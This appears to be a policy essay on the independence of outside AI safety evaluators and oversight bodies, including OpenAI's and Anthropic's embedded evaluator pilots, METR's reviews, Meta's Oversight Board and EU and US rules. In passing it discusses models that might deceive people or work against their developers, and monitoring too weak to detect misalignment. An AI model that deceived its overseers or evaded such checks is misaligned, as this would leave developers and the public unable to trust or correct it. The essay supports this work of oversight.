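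Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Suppose Transluce finds that one of these models deceives people and that OpenAI's tests fail to detect this. Transluce can tell OpenAI, and the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also tell the public that restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers would not know whether the missing evidence concerned a minor fault or serious deception.

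Internal-only models were one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, so this is a large exception. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in not showing competitors what its next model can do. A fixed delay might protect that interest, and Transluce could then publish the results even if OpenAI had never released the model.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. This is a better route than most ethics boards had, but it stays within OpenAI and the foundation whose board oversees it. The AstraZeneca safety board, by contrast, could write to two government agencies. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route for serious AI concerns that a company's own governance has failed to address.

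Even without a fee, Transluce has an incentive to be gentle. It and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, after the pilot, but haven't settled the details. Transluce would lose little by losing six weeks of unpaid work, but a blunt report might put the next assessment at risk. It has other work, including public research that needs no company's permission, which should make losing the follow-up easier to bear. A binding agreement on the second assessment before the first report came out would reduce the incentive more.

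### Commercial and personal ties

Accenture's independence has been controversial because it does so much other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. In a letter, researchers asked for evaluators without such commercial ties.

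Being a large customer could help Accenture evaluate Anthropic independently, because it could survive without Anthropic's money and Anthropic would notice if it left. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its safety work. But Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could alarm its own customers and leave it having to explain why it had recommended Claude to them.

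Anthropic agrees that paying its evaluators directly is not ideal, and would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. This is a fair reason to begin with direct payment, since waiting for one could mean years without any evaluators. It does not explain why Anthropic chose Accenture, when it could have paid a firm with which it did no other business.

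A shared pool might not be enough, since the Gujarat scheme combined central payment with a lottery and repeat measurements. If Anthropic still chose its evaluator, a firm that wanted the work would have reason to please Anthropic, whoever paid. An independent body could address more of the problem by choosing from a list of qualified firms, and a second team could repeat some of the tests.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so critics have focused on its social ties. Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that people in a comparable position often couldn't audit a company's accounts, since an accountant who had lived with or dated a client's staff would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thought METR had too few people for the job.

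Hwang and Kim's findings on directors' social ties make this a reasonable worry. METR's openness about its ties lets readers discount its findings, but it doesn't weaken the ties. But few people understand how these companies train models, and many of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude most of the evaluators who could do the work.

An evaluator may also have a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it. Mowshowitz cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But an evaluator's owners could gain far more from a sale than from any fee, so even without a firm offer they could be wary of offending a possible buyer. OpenAI's protocols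 for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. If those periods only restricted employees changing jobs, they would not cover the sale of a company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of whether an evaluator stays candid after repeated dealings with the same company. METR published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, then reviewed two more Anthropic risk reports in March and May 2026. For each of the 2026 reports, METR wrote one review of the original and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to publish. The reviews may have prompted some of these changes, though Anthropic might have planned them anyway.

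On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the conclusions about misalignment in Anthropic's latest risk report. Misalignment is the danger that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had just raised its own rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that "low" was probably right as of July. Their confidence came more from the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe than from Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

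The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

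METR had based this review only on the internal report, under terms it agreed before Anthropic announced its plans for embedded evaluators. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August, which led to two more publications on 5 November. They addressed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models improve very quickly has less time to notice problems.

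In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but described this judgement as substantially uncertain.

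In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

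The public statement was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean well short of a doubling. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out, and METR did so after a year of reviewing Anthropic's reports.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But a company could also give this reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers cannot check which redactions were necessary. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not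 discuss.

Greater access for METR left the public with a smaller share of the evidence. In October, METR worked from one document, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR had interviews and extensive internal data, but most of the best evidence stayed secret. The second assessment is still more valuable if METR's judgement is sound, though readers have to trust METR more. An outside expert with no stake in Anthropic could read the unredacted report and check that each redaction protected something sensitive.

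METR criticised Anthropic's methods, disputed its description of the speed-up, and said how much Anthropic had redacted, so these reviews do not suggest that METR has become deferential. A sceptic could reply that METR still agreed with the company on the central question each time, and that Anthropic can tolerate criticism of its methods as long as the overall verdict is "low risk". METR did not tell Anthropic to stop a costly project in either the October or the November review. Its agreement on misalignment also rests mainly on the limits of the July models. That argument will weaken as models improve, so METR will need a different one if the next report reaches the same verdict about much more capable models.

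### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR conducted about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, or between one and two a week.

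At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This may work for routine questions, but an employee with a serious complaint about a manager would have to let the company know they wanted to make it.

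OpenAI dismissed three of its researchers in October 2026, the month before it announced the pilots. Whatever the reason, colleagues who remember the dismissals may be more cautious about being seen with an outsider who is looking for faults. Even the risk of a missed promotion would be enough to keep many people quiet. INPO does not make public what plant staff say, but AI evaluators would also need to keep some conversations from the company.

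OpenAI has also limited what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Apollo cannot use what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but the most useful thing an employee knows may be undocumented. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A long list of refusals would be informative, though readers would have to guess what the employees had said.

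### Objections to the OpenAI pilots

Critics mostly compared the pilots with Altman's promise. Von Arx said the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning that promise, and Mowshowitz worried that it was retreating from the stronger commitment.

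OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. But the assessors do not describe this as what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

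The pilots meet some of the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo and Transluce can say when redactions have affected their conclusions, and Transluce can take serious concerns to a board committee. The pilots differ most from the recommendations in time and scope. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Transluce will assess OpenAI for six weeks and Apollo for four months, so their findings will cover only those periods, and OpenAI will know when each assessment is due to end.

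Apollo has been the most openly dissatisfied of the four, although it had worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it called its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement, and it has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

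Apollo publicly complained about its access a few weeks into its four-month project at OpenAI, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But it had accepted terms that it said fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Outsiders would have known even less if Apollo had refused, but its acceptance lets OpenAI say that a respected critic is working inside the company. Apollo plans two public reports. If it concludes in them that it could not tell whether the models were working against their developers, OpenAI will be able to say that Apollo found no such behaviour, and Apollo will have to make clear that it was not in a position to find it.

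## When does a company have to act on outside advice?

Apollo can complain publicly that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's assignment, but it cannot make OpenAI widen it. A company may have to act on outside advice, or even ask for it, because of past practice, a public promise, a contract, its corporate charter, or a statute.

| Source of the duty | Who can enforce it | What a breach usually costs |
|---|---|---|
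| Past practice | As a rule, nobody | Complaints, resignations, lost trust |
| Public promise | Journalists, customers and politicians; a court only if the promise misled buyers or investors | Bad publicity, occasionally a lawsuit |
| Contract or charter | Those who signed it, trustees, some shareholders, sometimes a state attorney general | Damages, a court order, or directors losing their seats |
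| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | Fines |

Advisors whom a company has consulted for years expect it to continue. Courts sometimes protect that expectation when a government has done the consulting. In 1984 Britain's highest court accepted that ministers should normally have consulted the unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, because they had always done so, but it excused them on national security grounds. A private company seldom has a similar duty to its advisors.

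Employees who work with outsiders can face the same uncertainty. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026 although they had kept to its working norms, which encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. If their account is right, a norm that outside evaluators relied on changed without notice.

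A public promise is easier to cite against the company. When Axon failed to consult its ethics board as promised, nine members resigned and the company got some bad headlines, but the members could hardly have sued. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against promises that mislead consumers, and shareholders can sue over statements that misled investors. But such cases would be hard to win, because few people buy a product or a share because the company promised to listen to a panel.

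A court can enforce a contract, but usually only at the request of someone who signed it. A teenager whom an advisory council's advice would have protected usually couldn't enforce the council's agreement with the company. A corporate charter can go further by giving an outside body votes. Only a statute binds companies that haven't agreed to be bound, and its strength depends on what legislators wrote and whether a regulator enforces it.

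### Binding rulings and optional advice at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board is the best case for comparing these duties, because it can overrule the company on some questions and only advise it on others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first suggested something like a Supreme Court for the company in April 2018, shortly before he appeared in Congress. Meta announced the first members in 2020. They can serve up to three terms of three years, and according to Meta's *Oversight Board Facts*, the company cannot fire them.

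Meta paid $130 million into an independent trust to fund its Oversight Board and added $150 million in 2022 (Douek, 2024, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*). The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back if a ruling embarrasses it. None of the five technology companies' boards had this protection.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Oversight Board (2024) describes its rulings as binding unless carrying them out could break the law. Meta must also apply a ruling to identical posts in a similar context. But the Board's charter provides no means of enforcement, and Douek points out that the rulings bind Meta only as long as it agrees to be bound. Meta appears to have complied anyway, perhaps because restoring or removing one post is a small concession,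 while openly defying its own "Supreme Court" would attract press coverage.

The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to reply publicly to these recommendations but does not have to follow them. When Douek wrote, the Board could not rule on several matters that affect Meta's business more than any single post, including advertising, groups, and how widely Meta's systems spread a post.

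The Board's best-known case shows how limited a binding ruling can be. In May 2021, the Board agreed that Meta had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but found that an "indefinite" suspension broke Meta's own rules. Meta had to set a definite penalty, but the Board let the company choose it. Meta chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

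### How much of the Board's advice Meta has followed

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a success rate of 74 per cent for an earlier total of 317, but that figure includes work in progress and changes Meta said it was already making.

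An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 separates finished work from the rest, for 89 recommendations:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Meta had completed 21 of the 89 recommendations, or 24 per cent. It had finished half of those on transparency but only 6 of the 43 on policy. The 89 are not a fair sample of all 326, since the list presumably leaves out work Meta finished in earlier years, and some of the policy recommendations may have been recent. Still, work in progress probably makes up a large part of the Board's 74 per cent.

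Some of the finished work is useful. Following the Board's guidance, Meta began telling users more precisely when it had removed a post because a government reported it as illegal. Turner reports that notification rates rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram over a year. Douek objects that all such counts record whether Meta did what the Board asked, but not whether users were better off.

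Other recommendations have gone unmet for years. After Brazil's presidential election in October 2022, the Board asked Meta to develop and share measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only totals, such as the number of accounts it had removed, which do not show what it missed or wrongly took down.

### The policy changes of January 2025

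In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta also stopped proactively scanning for less serious violations. According to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Zuckerberg said the earlier system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates.

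Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that Meta had sometimes consulted the Board about major policy changes, but did not this time. The Board had no right to be consulted, only an expectation based on past practice. In April 2025, it complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The Board also made 17 recommendations. It could still order Meta to remove a particular post, but could only advise Meta to change the rule that allowed it.

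Meta later consulted the Board about extending community notes, in which users add context to one another's posts, beyond the United States. In September 2026, Meta was preparing to test them in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed Meta's decision to follow its recommendation to test carefully before expanding. But the Board had not received the first report it had asked for, on how Meta would decide whether a country was too risky. The Board therefore influenced how Meta introduced community notes abroad, although it had no say in the decision to adopt them.

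### The Board's uncertain future

An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. In 2024, Meta promised the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years. It cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta had also told Board members it might stop paying after 2028, and it was referring fewer cases to them.

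In May 2026, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the Board had extra money to keep running through 2028 and that Meta had renewed its promise to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. Rooprai (2026) noted in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* that the Board did not disclose the amount. *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* cites Platformer for the $13 million figure, which is less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year.

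The Oversight Board has 20 members and remains active. In July it published its first evaluation of AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), which covered models from Meta and four other developers. The Board found that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Its sharp statement about elections came five months after the extra funding, so dependence on Meta has not kept it quiet. But members who expect the money to end in 2028 have less to lose by being blunt, like the evaluator in the earlier example during the last years of its contract.

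### Two bodies with formal power over AI developers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect directors, and the directors they have chosen now form a majority of the board. The trust cannot stop the release of a model, but a majority of directors could, and they could also replace the chief executive. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

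The Trust has publicly used its power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. No public record shows that the directors it appointed have overruled management on a safety question. But they do not owe their seats to the chief executive, which is probably an advantage given what Coles and colleagues found about co-opted boards.

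In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), Yoshino and Lemos praised the Trust as an innovation but objected that its governing agreement was not public, that trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders kept poorly understood powers to override it. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which would like AI companies as clients, but their objections are reasonable. A trustee who needs re-election every year has less security than a member of Meta's board, and outsiders cannot judge how strong the Trust is without knowing what it would take to override it.

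Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its mission against profit. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by a dangerous model could not sue for a breach of it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* explains that the Committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. It is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which chooses the Committee's members from its own directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the Committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it to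 go ahead. Public officials therefore have an interest in whether the Committee keeps this power, an interest they did not have in the case of Axon's board or Twitter's council.

The public doesn't know whether the Committee has ever used the power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had stopped a release or required changes, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a committee that never objects from one whose objections OpenAI always settles before launch. The Committee could make the difference visible without revealing any secrets by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and changed.

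The dismissed OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the Committee, among others. Directors have legal duties and can see confidential material, so it makes sense for them to hold a veto, but they aren't outsiders the way members of the Oversight Board are.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have their systems tested internally and externally before release. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September. Apple followed in 2024. None of the commitments was legally binding.

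In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The scores relied on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without describing how could still score low. But the low scores seem fair, because a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little reassurance.

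Companies' own accounts are a poor way to check whether they kept their promises. OpenAI's February 2025 update on the promises it made at international AI summits describes serious work, such as testing by METR, Apollo and government institutes. It also mentions a clean-energy hackathon and a phone number for talking to ChatGPT. Despite all this detail about what OpenAI did, it is hard to tell from the update which promises the company had failed to keep.

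Promises to the government multiplied in 2026:

- In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials test models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).
- In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that the period for voluntary review had shrunk from 90 days in an earlier version to 30.
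- In August, a White House meeting with the leading companies produced a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints that its terms were secret.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cited when it announced its embedded pilots, followed in September. Congress has not enacted it, so on its own it gives evaluators no right of access and regulators no power to impose fines. The White House could still pressure a company that ignored it, for instance over government contracts. That might be a stronger threat than many small fines, but it depends on what the president at the time wants, and an administration on good terms with a company could overlook a breach.

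Evaluators have tried to make the companies' pledges more precise. After Altman and others promised to embed evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include full editorial control for evaluators and no payment that depends on the findings. A company could make these conditions enforceable by writing them into its contracts. Until then, critics can judge the company by the letter, but the company is not obliged to meet its conditions.

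### What the law requires on external evaluation

The European Union's rules come closest to making outside evaluation compulsory. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under the Code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

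The company's report to the EU's AI Office must include any available reports from these evaluators, or explain why it used none. Evaluators can therefore reach a public authority, much as the AstraZeneca board could. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the Code, even though it had set up the Oversight Board. Companies that have not signed must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

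Under the Code, the company still chooses the evaluator, decides how much risk is acceptable and does not have to accept the evaluator's conclusions. But if it launched a model against the evaluator's advice, it would in practice have to defend that decision to a regulator that could read the evaluator's report. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, even though the evaluator cannot veto the launch.

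California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies largely on companies publishing their own safety plans.

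California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law can turn a voluntary promise into a duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its published framework for both California and the EU, says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI would comply with that sentence even if it consulted no one. The wording is looser than the EU Code's requirement, although OpenAI has repeatedly used outside evaluators. Legislators could fix this by requiring each framework to state which models outsiders will test, and when.

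### Would binding powers make companies more cautious about advisors?

If advisors could overrule a company, the company might choose advisors it expected to agree with it, or tell its advisors less. Either could leave the public worse off than it would be with an outspoken panel that had no power.

Meta's experience gives only limited support to the worry about appointments. The first members of the Oversight Board included former judges and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and later members publicly rebuked the company. Meta protected itself mainly by limiting what the Board could rule on. Douek compares this to authoritarian governments that allow their courts some independence but keep them away from the issues that matter most to the regime. Douek also found that the Board had often avoided the hardest questions it was allowed to decide, so even distinguished members with secure positions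 may use their powers cautiously.

The worry about information has some basis too. In 2021, the Board said Meta had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. Meta had hardly mentioned it during the Trump case. But taking away advisors' power to overrule a company does not guarantee that it will be candid with them. Axon's ethics board had no veto, and the company still did not show it the plan for drones in schools.

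Competition may limit what a company tells its advisors more than binding rulings do. Some AI companies have privately told the Oversight Board that they would be open to working with it, but Meta would have to agree to change the Board's governing documents, and had not done so by April 2026. Engadget's source said the Board had received confidential briefings for years from Meta, which now competes with those companies in AI. Working for several rivals could make the Board less dependent on Meta's money, and Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests it might also reduce bias, but Meta might then tell the Board less.

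A company has less reason to fear a body that can demand an answer than one that can stop a launch. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies should have to respond publicly to advisory recommendations as well as binding decisions, and that members should have fixed terms and irrevocable funding. Because Meta has a duty to respond, outsiders can count the 326 recommendations and see which are unfinished. A veto could then cover a few decisions, such as releasing a model that has failed a test the company agreed to in advance. The company would still have a motive to appoint lenient people to a body with that veto, so someone else should choose its members.

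## Which signs tell accountability from capture?

Few companies publish anything like Meta's replies to its Oversight Board. Even with a full count of recommendations, an observer would need other kinds of evidence, and some idea of how much is enough, to tell accountability from capture.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

To prove that a regulator has been captured, Carpenter and Moss require a public interest stated in checkable terms, a shift away from it, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. Someone who accuses an outside advisor of capture need not prove that the company planned it, but must still show that dealings with the company, rather than new evidence or a better product, changed the advice. For an ethics board, that might require a charter saying whom the board protects, dated votes on similar proposals over several years, and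 a record of what the company did between the votes, such as replacing critics.

Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence of capture to a bitter argument between a son and his father days before the father is murdered. The argument is reason to question the son, but not enough to convict him. They are just as cautious about the case of an American telecommunications official who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company just over a year later. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting their standard for capture. Even there, they found proof that the airlines had caused the shift in policy "elusive".

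A close relationship between an advisor and a company isn't enough to show capture, because the advisor can learn where to look for faults through the same meetings that produce a friendship. Agreement is also weak evidence of capture, since two honest people with the same evidence should often agree.

The eight signs below fall short of that standard, but they can make one explanation more likely than another. An article in ProMarket suggested that a widely accepted index of capture might make officials think harder about industry influence, but acknowledged that there are too few measures and too few unbiased people to apply them. Rating advisors with a single score would be risky, because capture can improve some of the signs. For example, a company can easily follow all of its council's recommendations if the council has stopped recommending anything difficult.

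### What the company does with the advice

Whether a company follows costly advice is probably the most informative sign. Suppose a company follows 18 of its council's 20 recommendations and announces a success rate of 90 per cent. Seventeen of the 20 cost it nothing, because they asked for things like clearer wording on a settings page, and the company followed all of them. The other three would have delayed a product or reduced revenue, and the company followed one of them, a rate of 33 per cent.

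The acceptance rate a company announces can rise while its relationship with the council gets worse. If the council grows tired of losing and the next year makes 19 free recommendations and one costly one, the company can refuse the costly one and still announce 95 per cent. Three costly recommendations are too few to judge a company by. A company that accepts half of them in the long run would still have an even chance of accepting at most one of three.

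Someone outside the company should estimate what each recommendation would cost before the company replies, because managers later have reason to exaggerate the cost of both the advice they refused and the advice they took. The record of the technology boards supports using cost as a sign, since the companies took inexpensive advice far more readily than expensive advice. But managers can game this sign by presenting the loss of a product as a concession when they had already given it up. A company may also be right to refuse advice, because councils make mistakes.

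An observer can tell whether a company consulted its advisors before deciding by comparing the date they first saw the proposal with the date managers committed to it. When OpenAI briefed its well-being council on erotic chat, it had already told members that it intended to go ahead. A company can make the dates look better by postponing the formal decision until after the meeting, even if engineers have been building the product for months. Budgets and supplier contracts are therefore better evidence than the date on an announcement. A company can also consult advisors early but too narrowly, for example by asking how to word a warning but not whether to launch.

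When a company refuses advice, it should give written reasons. An observer can count how many refusals were explained by an agreed deadline, then ask a reader with no stake in the company whether each explanation addressed the advice. The second step matters because a company can reply without answering the point. When DeepMind's reviewers asked about promises that went beyond its contracts, for example, it responded by describing the contracts.

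*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for licensed outside bodies that check AI systems. The company would either fix a problem or dispute the finding with reasons. The evaluator would retest any fix, a panel of other evaluators would consider technical disputes, and unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. A company could still hide a weak argument in a long reply, but the retest would show whether it had fixed the problem.

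### What advisors can publish, and what happens next

Unwelcome findings should reach the public. The simplest measure is how many of an advisor's adverse findings become public, how long that takes, and how much the company removes. The non-profit SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, lets developers mark confidential business information for redaction but does not let them hide unfavourable results. It also says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the company's so that the company cannot quote it out of context.

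This sign can mislead if the published criticism is mild and omits the serious problem. A company might tolerate complaints about its methods as long as the overall verdict is reassuring, or it might prevent a bad verdict by withholding data. To discourage withholding, Kalkar and colleagues would treat "insufficient evidence" as a proper result of an evaluation. A company that withheld data would then gain little, because the public would learn that it had not shown its model to be safe.

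Another sign is whether an advisor keeps access after criticising the company. This is harder to observe because companies rarely say why they stopped inviting someone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator could publish how many models it could test, for how many weeks, and how many staff interviews it had, both before and after a critical report. If it had three unreleased models for two months before the report and one model for two weeks afterwards, its access shrank even though its contract continued.

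Security concerns might explain why a critical evaluator lost access, so it helps to know whether milder evaluators lost it at the same time. Keeping access is also weak evidence of accountability if the evaluator never said anything the company minded. NASA's removal of most of its safety panel could have been either retaliation or renewal, which shows how hard it is to interpret a loss of access.

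### How advisors get their positions and leave them

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for having someone other than the company handle appointment and payment, though it changed both together and added repeat measurements. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An observer should find out who can appoint, remove and pay an advisor, and what share of the advisor's income comes from the company. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have some protection, because no one can end their contracts without the consent of a separate group of trustees.

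Whether a developer funds an outside adviser can depend on what counts as the developer's money. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the organisation received nothing from AI developers themselves in 2025, but 6 per cent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Some of these donors may want evaluators to be tough on their employers, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. Still, describing this as "no company funding" would leave out the source of 38 per cent of its revenue.

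A pooled fund can have a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, start such a fund. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have legislators require companies to pay into the fund and bar both companies and evaluators from running it. Their version would take longer to set up but would be harder for the companies to influence.

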